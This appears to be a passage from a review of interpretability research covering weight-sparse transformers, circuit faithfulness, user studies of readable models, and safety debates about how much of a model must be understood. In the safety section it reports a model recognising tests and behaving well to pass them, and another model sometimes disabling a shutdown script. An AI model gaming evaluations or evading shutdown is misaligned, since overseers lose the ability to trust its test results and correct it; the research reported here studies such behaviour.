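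Another circuit determines whether the model closes a list with one bracket or two. It detects opening brackets, averages the detector's output over all the tokens so far and compares the average with a threshold. Gao and colleagues realised that such a model must close too few brackets when a nested list is long enough. Suppose the threshold is 0.15. A nested list with two opening brackets in 10 tokens gives an average of 0.2, so the model correctly closes two brackets. With two opening brackets in 40 tokens, the average is 0.05, and the model closes only one.

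The full sparse model failed on long lists, as the team had predicted. Adding unmatched brackets in a comment caused the opposite mistake. The long lists also caused errors in ordinary models of similar ability, so reading the sparse model's circuit had revealed a fault in models whose circuits nobody had examined.

### Why sparse weights are expensive

Gao and colleagues estimate that a weight-sparse model needs 100 to 1,000 times as much computing power to train and run as an ordinary model of the same ability. By comparison, Steerling-8B's concept module added 4% to its parameters.

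A network full of zeros is slower partly because of the hardware. Graphics processors get most of their speed from units that multiply solid blocks of numbers. According to the paper's appendix, Nvidia's H100 chip can do about 989 trillion operations per second on such blocks and about 60 trillion on everything else. Scattered nonzero weights don't form solid blocks, so loading them as blocks wastes computation on the zeros, and handling them one by one gives up about 94% of the chip's speed.

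Training also requires extra computation, because the algorithm must calculate an update for every weight, including those that are currently zero, to decide which should be nonzero. The optimiser keeps running averages for every weight too, and discarding most of these averages made the models noticeably worse.

Better software could make weight-sparse models more efficient, but the team argues that no hardware could make scattered weights as efficient as solid blocks, because each weight would need its own path from memory to the arithmetic circuits. They think weight-sparse models will probably never match the abilities of the most advanced models. In *the difference between activation sparsity, circuit sparsity, and weight sparsity*, one of the researchers calls the compute needed for training a "terrible cost" that they accept because the model's circuits are so clean.

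With the number of nonzero weights fixed, wider networks had both a lower loss and smaller circuits, because training could choose from more possible connections. But the team has not managed to keep models readable beyond tens of millions of nonzero weights, and Steerling-8B has hundreds of times that many parameters.

Interpreting the circuits also takes human work. The researchers interpreted only three by hand, from two models, and chose them because they looked simple. Each took a researcher about a day. The third, which tracks whether a variable holds a set or a string, did not separate fully into units with one meaning each. Nobody has interpreted a whole weight-sparse transformer, so these models are not fully interpretable in the way a small decision tree is.

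The team suggests using sparse models to study ordinary ones rather than to replace them. They trained a sparse model alongside an ordinary one, with linear maps that translate between the two at every layer. When they changed the sparse model's "type of quotation mark" unit and translated that change into the ordinary model, the ordinary model became much more likely to choose the other mark. The effect was weaker on a second task. Users would run only the ordinary model, but someone would still have to train the sparse one.

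### When the circuit is not what the model does

A small circuit that solves a task may not be the one the model uses. Drori (2026), in *Weight-sparse circuits may be interpretable yet unfaithful*, trained sparse transformers on short stories and reproduced the main result on two of three tasks. On the third, choosing between a full stop and a question mark, only some of the sparse models had smaller circuits than the ordinary one.

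Drori then ran the search on a nonsense task, in which the next word should be "is" after a sentence with a male name and "when" after one with a female name. There was no reason for the model to have learned this rule, yet the search found a circuit of about 30 units that followed it more than 95% of the time. The circuit for a sensible task, choosing "he" or "she", had about 10 units. By freezing the right combination of other units, the search can apparently build a mechanism that the original model never used.

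Another test used sentences such as "when Mia was at the store, Leo urged", where the next word should be "her". In the sentences used for the search, the two people always had opposite genders, so a circuit could use the first name, or use the second and choose the opposite pronoun. When both people had the same gender, the full model still gave the right pronoun an average probability of 81%, so it must have used the first name. Many of the circuits gave it a probability near zero, so they must have used the second. Repeating the search with a different random start could change which kind of circuit it found.

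As Drori points out, these results are stronger evidence against the search method than against sparse weights. Drori also set the removed units to zero, whereas Gao and colleagues set them to their average values, which may give more faithful circuits. But Gao and colleagues acknowledge that their own circuits fail a stricter test, which allows an irrelevant unit's value to be replaced with any value it takes on other text. Their interpretation of the bracket circuit is better supported, because it correctly predicted mistakes that the full model makes.

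### Reading one weight at a time

Examining each weight across all kinds of text avoids the search for circuits. Marin-Llobet and Heimersheim (2026), in *Individual Parameters in Weight-Sparse Transformers Appear Interpretable*, automated this for the weights in feed-forward networks. They set one weight to zero and recorded where the model's predictions changed most. A language model was then given those places and wrote a short computer program to describe them, such as "the current word is *import* or *from*".

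To test the description, they restored the weight only in the places it identified. If the description is good, this should recover at least 75% of the accuracy lost by deleting the weight, and restoring the weight everywhere else should recover no more than 25%. The description must also apply to no more than half of the text, since one that fits all text wouldn't explain what the weight does. For the weight associated with *import* and *from*, the two recovery figures were 100% and 0%.

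The strictest version of the test required a description to work reliably on ten new samples of text. The table shows the share of nonzero weights that passed.

| Model | Weights with a reliable description |
|---|---|
| Gao and colleagues, sparse | 15.0% |
| Drori, sparse | 9.6% |
| Drori, ordinary | 1.5% |
| Pythia-70m, ordinary | 0.4% |

Sparse training made individual weights much easier to describe. Drori's two models provide the most direct comparison because they had the same architecture and training text. Among the weights that mattered most to a sparse model's predictions, about a quarter passed.

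Even in the best model, 85% of the nonzero weights had no reliable description. Some of them may be readable by other means, because the programs used only a few neighbouring tokens and could not express a condition such as "inside an open quotation". Marin-Llobet and Heimersheim also stress that a description shows when a weight matters, not what it computes. In one neuron that responds to numbers, the nine incoming weights had separate descriptions, including one-digit, two-digit and three-digit numbers. These descriptions show what activates the neuron, but a reader would still have to trace its outgoing connections to learn how the model uses the number.

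## How much of a model do people need to understand?

Designers usually judge readability by counting leaves, concepts or connections and assuming that fewer is better. Experiments can test whether users can predict what a readable model will do, and whether it helps them make better decisions.

### A visible formula for apartment prices

In *Manipulating and Measuring Model Interpretability*, Poursabzi-Sangdeh, Wortman Vaughan and colleagues (2018) ran four experiments with 3,800 people recruited online. Participants estimated the prices of New York apartments with help from a linear regression. Everyone saw the same eight facts about each apartment and the same predictions, but the model used either two features (bathrooms and floor area) or all eight, and its weights were either shown ("clear") or hidden ("black box").

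The first experiment had 1,250 participants, 252 of whom worked without a model. The others guessed what the model would predict for each of 12 apartments, saw the prediction, and then gave their own estimate of the price. People with the clear two-feature model were best at guessing its predictions. They beat the other three groups by about 0.9 standard deviations, going by the reported test statistic. People with the clear eight-feature model were the worst, behind even those with a black box.

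Being able to predict the model's output did not help people use it. On ten ordinary apartments, the group with the clear two-feature model followed its predictions no more closely than the group with the eight-feature black box. Both groups would have done better, on average, by accepting the predictions.

The last two apartments were unusual. One had a single bedroom and three bathrooms. The model adds \$350,000 per bathroom, so the second and third bathrooms raised its prediction by \$700,000. People who could see that weight stayed closer to the inflated price than people with a black box did, by about 0.2 standard deviations, even though seeing it might have helped them catch the mistake. A second experiment, with 750 people and prices a tenth as high, gave the same result.

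In the third experiment, 1,000 people estimated every price before they saw the model, and the clear model no longer made them worse at catching mistakes. In the fourth, about half of 800 participants saw a warning whenever an apartment had an odd combination of rooms. The clear model again made people worse at catching mistakes without the warning, but had no significant effect with it. Poursabzi-Sangdeh and colleagues think the extra numbers distracted people from the apartment itself. They suggest, but did not test, hiding the weights until a user asks for them.

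In these experiments, laypeople had only a few minutes to get used to a fully interpretable model. The researchers did benefit from the visible weights. They chose the apartment with three bathrooms because they could see from the formula that the model would overprice it.

### Rebuilding a picture with sliders

*Evaluating the Interpretability of Generative Models by Interactive Reconstruction* (Ross, Chen and colleagues, 2021) tested whether people can use the coordinates of an embedding. Participants saw a generated picture, a target picture and a control for each coordinate, usually a slider. They had to adjust the controls until the two pictures nearly matched, and could skip a target after 30 or 45 seconds. Someone who knows that the third slider changes the size of a shape can go straight to it instead of experimenting.

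Each figure in the table is the average share of targets that 15 people matched using five coordinates. An ordinary autoencoder compresses and reconstructs pictures like a VAE, but without the VAE's penalty. For the shapes and the wavy lines, the team knew the true factors and could build a perfectly disentangled model.

| Model | Drawn shapes | Wavy lines | Handwritten digits |
|---|---|---|---|
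| Ordinary autoencoder | 15% | 34% | 38% |
| VAE | 51% | 63% | 40% |
| InfoGAN (disentangled without labels) | – | – | 51% |
| VAE with a total-correlation penalty | – | – | 62% |
| The same, trained with digit labels | – | – | 73% |
| True factors | 75% | 83% | – |

The ranking agreed with standard disentanglement scores on the shapes and lines. Researchers had not previously checked these scores against human understanding. On the digits, the best model had used labels in training, which fits Locatello and colleagues' theorem that data alone cannot determine the factors.

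With 15 people per group, small differences between models are unreliable. The figures for digits are also somewhat too high, because the team excluded participants who matched none of the seven targets. For an autoencoder with ten coordinates, they kept only 42% of participants.

A comparison task shows how a test of understanding can go wrong. Other participants judged whether one coordinate of a picture was low, medium or high, using example pictures for each level. They could do this by matching pictures without understanding the coordinate. On the wavy lines, people scored 81% with the ordinary autoencoder and 65% with the true factors.

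The slider results support the claim that disentangled coordinates are easier for people to use. They apply only to the embedding, because these models generate pictures and have no head that makes a decision.

### How many concepts can people handle?

In *Overlooked Factors in Concept-based Explanations*, Ramaswamy, Kim and colleagues (2022) had 125 people, recruited online, work through a linear head's predictions for ten photographs of scenes such as bedrooms. Three groups were given lists of 8, 16 or 32 concepts and ticked the ones they could see in each photograph. A program added up the weights of the ticked concepts for each of four types of scene, and the type with the highest total counted as the model's prediction. A fourth group saw example photographs of each type instead of concepts.

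| Explanation | Median time per photograph | Present concepts that people found | Model's answer predicted |
|---|---|---|---|
| 8 concepts | 17.4 s | 71.7% | 64.8% |
| 16 concepts | 27.5 s | 61.0% | 63.2% |
| 32 concepts | 46.2 s | 56.8% | 63.6% |
| Example photographs | 11.6 s | – | 60.0% |

Guessing would give 25% accuracy. The study used only photographs for which ticking the correct concepts led to the model's answer, so the errors in the concept groups came from recognising concepts, not from the arithmetic. Using four times as many concepts took much longer and did not improve the predictions. The advantage of concepts over examples was small compared with the variation between participants.

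Ramaswamy and colleagues recommend a limit of 32 concepts, but this number comes from what people said they preferred. Participants chose between explanations with 4 to 64 concepts, knowing that longer ones accounted for more of the model's predictions. Most (82%) chose 8, 16 or 32 concepts, and 6% chose 64. The 112 bird attributes and the 33,000 concepts of the language model Steerling-8B both exceed the 32-concept limit, unless the user sees only the few that matter for a given prediction.

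### Do people make useful corrections?

Koh and colleagues simulated a radiologist's corrections by looking up the true findings. A real user has to notice that the model has predicted a concept wrongly, decide to change it, and judge the new answer.

In *The Impact of Concept Explanations and Interventions on Human-Machine Collaboration*, Furby, Cunnington and colleagues (2025) asked 12 doctors and trainees with expertise in dermatology to diagnose ten skin images each with help from a concept bottleneck model. The model diagnosed 70% of the images correctly. The seven participants who changed any of the model's concepts were 78.6% accurate, compared with 78.0% for the other five. Only 14 of their 93 changes altered the model's diagnosis.

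In a second study, 104 people, mostly university staff and students, played blackjack with a model that suggested moves. When players changed a concept, they agreed with the model 86.7% of the time, compared with 77.1% otherwise, but their accuracy was not significantly higher. In the skin study, however, the doctors agreed less often with the model's first answer on images where they changed a concept (65.6%, compared with 81.8% otherwise). Furby and colleagues conclude that changing concepts helped the doctors judge how far to trust the model. But the doctors may have changed concepts on images where they already disagreed with it.

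Bogani, Debole and colleagues (2026), in *Are Concept Bottleneck Models Effective as Decision-Support Systems?*, point out that the blackjack groups had only 13 people each and that neither study had a group without a model. They ran two larger experiments, one in which 363 people sorted emails into legitimate and fraudulent, and one in which 342 people told two species of sparrow apart. Each person classified ten items. The model used six concepts and a linear head, and classified eight of the ten correctly.

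| Help given | Emails | Sparrows |
|---|---|---|
| None | 76% | 73% |
| Model's answer | 81% | 79% |
| Answer and concepts | 83% | 82% |
| Answer and concepts that users could change | 83% | 83% |

Showing people the concepts did not significantly increase their overall accuracy compared with showing only the answer. But on emails that the model had misclassified, people who saw fixed concepts were right 68% of the time, against 55% for people who saw only the answer. In the apartment experiments, people did worse when the model was wrong if they could see its weights. This may be because six coloured boxes are easier to check against an email than a column of weights is against an apartment.

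People mostly changed concepts that were wrong. In the sparrow study they changed 33% of the wrong concepts and 5% of the correct ones. But about a third of the people who could change concepts never did. Without them, the group's accuracy on sparrows was 86%, which was higher than that of the group shown only the answer, though the difference was barely significant (p = 0.049). Leaving them out undermines the random assignment, because people who choose to change concepts may be more careful anyway. Bogani and colleagues argue that carefulness is unlikely to explain the whole gain, because the same exclusion made no difference on emails. They conclude that concept bottlenecks help when the task seems difficult, the concepts are easy to see and users engage with them.

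This experiment tested an embedding together with a simple head, while the encoder remained a black box. The team chose sparrow photographs in which every concept was clearly visible, so people could check the encoder's output by eye. Users in other fields may not be able to make this check.

### The case for a fully readable model

Most of these participants were using a model to make quick decisions. Rudin's case for full interpretability also concerns the people who build, check and challenge a model. Rudin and colleagues prefer fully interpretable models for most tabular problems and accept networks with readable parts for images, sound and text. They think interpretability is probably unnecessary for low-stakes uses such as advertising, or when a person can directly check the output, such as an outline of the heart's chambers.

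A readable model lets users decide whether to trust it, and they may decide not to. In both of Bogani and colleagues' experiments, people who changed concepts rated the model slightly lower on one question about its ability than people who saw only its answers.

Rudin argues that an explanation separate from the calculation may be wrong in the case that matters. An explanation that agrees with a black box 90% of the time is wrong in one case in ten, and the user can't tell which. Even an explanation that agrees closely may use different inputs from the black box. The news organisation ProPublica fitted a linear model that included race to the scores of COMPAS, a system for predicting rearrest, and accused COMPAS of depending on race. Rudin replies that COMPAS may not depend on race at all, except through the correlation of race with age and criminal record. An approximation can use race to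 reproduce scores that the original computed without it. People could settle the dispute by reading the COMPAS formula, but it is secret.

Lipton doubts that linear models and trees are always easier to understand. One reason is that large ones can be hard to follow, as the clear eight-feature model illustrates. Another is that a linear model often needs heavily processed inputs to match a deep network's performance. A hospital might replace a patient's temperature readings with dozens of averages and ratios. People could then follow the weighted sum without knowing what its terms mean, whereas a network that uses the original readings at least starts with inputs they recognise.

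A model like the hospital's would not qualify for Rudin, who prefers sparse models with meaningful columns. This is an answer to Lipton where such models are accurate enough. Rudin wrote in 2018 that she had not encountered a high-stakes application that needed a complete black box. The accuracy gaps on tabular benchmarks make it harder to assume now that no such application exists, though a small gap may be worth accepting when someone has to defend the decision.

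### Complete or partial understanding in AI safety

Nobody can replace a large language model with a short rule list. Researchers in mechanistic interpretability, who study the calculations inside neural networks, disagree about how much of such a model they should try to understand.

Leo Gao, whose team at OpenAI built the weight-sparse transformers, argues for complete understanding. Barez and colleagues call this goal ambitious interpretability and explain that only full understanding can rule out hidden failures or deception. Gao mainly argues that behaviour often fits several explanations. For example, a model that shares its developers' goals and one that pretends to share them may give the same answers in every test. He compares partial methods to debugging a program by printing a few values, when a proper debugger would show many wrong assumptions at once. Another argument is that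 a safety method that works for unknown reasons may stop working on a later model without warning.

Critics reply that complete understanding is out of reach. To be certain of even one answer about a network, a person must account for the whole network, because something elsewhere in it could overturn that answer. Also, when researchers switch off one component, others can take over its function. *Causality is Key for Interpretability Claims to Generalise* (2026) adds that finding a circuit that produces a behaviour does not show that it is the only one.

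*Assessing skeptical views of interpretability research* argues that neural networks should be easier to understand than living things because people designed and built them, and because they are closed and deterministic. It adds that biologists have not given up on understanding living things. This is a good reason to try, but biology has made progress without a complete account of any animal. Gao argues that researchers can measure progress without reaching the goal. For example, they can replace a network's internal values with values predicted from their explanations and see whether the network still performs well. Gao concedes that every existing method scores zero on the strictest measures.

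Google DeepMind's *A Pragmatic Vision for Interpretability* describes how Neel Nanda's team turned away from complete reverse-engineering in 2025. The team now judges its methods by how well they perform on proxy tasks, which are measurable problems on current models that stand in for safety problems it expects later.

Its main example is a test of Claude Sonnet 4.5, a language model that Anthropic released in 2025. The rate of misaligned behaviour in Anthropic's existing tests had unexpectedly fallen to 0%. The model had become better at recognising tests and was behaving well to pass them. When researchers subtracted a direction in its embedding that corresponded to this recognition, the rate rose to about 8%. Understanding one direction was enough to show that the test results were misleading.

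Sometimes researchers don't need access to the network's internals. In one experiment, Gemini 2.5 Pro sometimes disabled a script that would have shut it down. Its written reasoning suggested that it was confused about whether to finish its task first. When the researchers told it that shutdown took priority, it always complied.

The main objection to this approach is that success on a proxy task may not carry over to the real problem. Nanda's team acknowledges this risk, giving the example of a lie detector that only works when a model openly states that it is going to lie. The Claude experiment has a similar limit. It exposed misbehaviour that the tests had missed, but could not show that 8% was the full extent.

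*Scalable End-to-End Interpretability* proposes a third approach, which is to train an AI assistant to interpret other networks, for example by predicting how a network will behave when someone changes its internal values. The post agrees with Nanda that research needs measurable tasks, and with Gao that explanations must cover how a network combines its parts, but it calls Gao's route indirect and possibly impossible. An early version of the assistant, the Predictive Concept Decoder, is a concept bottleneck model that takes another network's internal values as input. Its encoder compresses these values into a short list of concepts, and its decoder answers questions about the network using only that list.

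Such an assistant can improve with more data and computing power, whereas a researcher took about a day to read one circuit in a weight-sparse transformer. But the assistant is itself a black box. Even if it learns everything about how the network works, people see only its concepts and answers, and the concepts may leak or have misleading names. The post suggests rewarding assistants for claims that people can test. This would help to catch false claims, but only about behaviours that somebody thinks to test.

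Work on models that are readable by design is partly practical and partly ambitious. Barez and colleagues observe that changing the architecture is a practical step towards the ambitious goal of understanding the model's mechanism.

### Which purposes need the whole model?

A readable concept layer can be enough for correcting a single prediction if the user can see that a concept is wrong and the head responds sensibly to the change. In the sparrow study, people classified 88% of photographs correctly when they had changed at least one concept and 79% when they had changed none, though they chose when to make changes. They didn't need to know how the encoder worked because they could check the concepts against the photograph.

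To contest a decision, people need to understand enough of the model to show that a fact is wrong or that the rule is unfair. A defendant judged by the three-rule CORELS list can check age, sex and number of prior offences, and can argue in court that age should not count. With COMPAS, a single typing error can give two people with identical histories different results, and neither can work out what happened. With a concept bottleneck, a patient can dispute a finding and recompute the grade if the head is readable and the model has no leakage or side channel, but can't dispute how the encoder arrived at the finding. With a deferring model, some people get a complete reason and others get none, and a person might contest that difference too.

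People can find a shortcut only if they can read the part of the model where it occurs. The shortcut was visible in the tree that played Pong by following the opponent's paddle, because both paddles were among its named inputs. In the prototype networks that relied on traces of image compression, the shortcut was hidden in the encoder, and the explanations looked normal. A fully interpretable model has no hidden part, but a reader still has to look for the fault. Most people in the apartment experiments could see the weight for bathrooms or could have inferred it from examples, and still overestimated the price.

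People can rule out a behaviour on all inputs by reading a model only if they read the whole calculation. The CORELS list never predicts an arrest for anyone aged 24 or over with three or fewer prior offences, as anyone can confirm by reading its three rules. A small tree on top of a knee network might give the worst grade only when the "narrowed joint" coordinate is positive. This doesn't guarantee that a healthy joint never gets the worst grade, because the encoder could wrongly make that coordinate positive. In a weight-sparse transformer, a circuit for closing quotation marks doesn't explain the connections outside it. For large language models, a readable layer or the circuits found so far can't prove that a behaviour never occurs. They can help people find cases of it, and a careful search that finds none can make the behaviour seem less likely.
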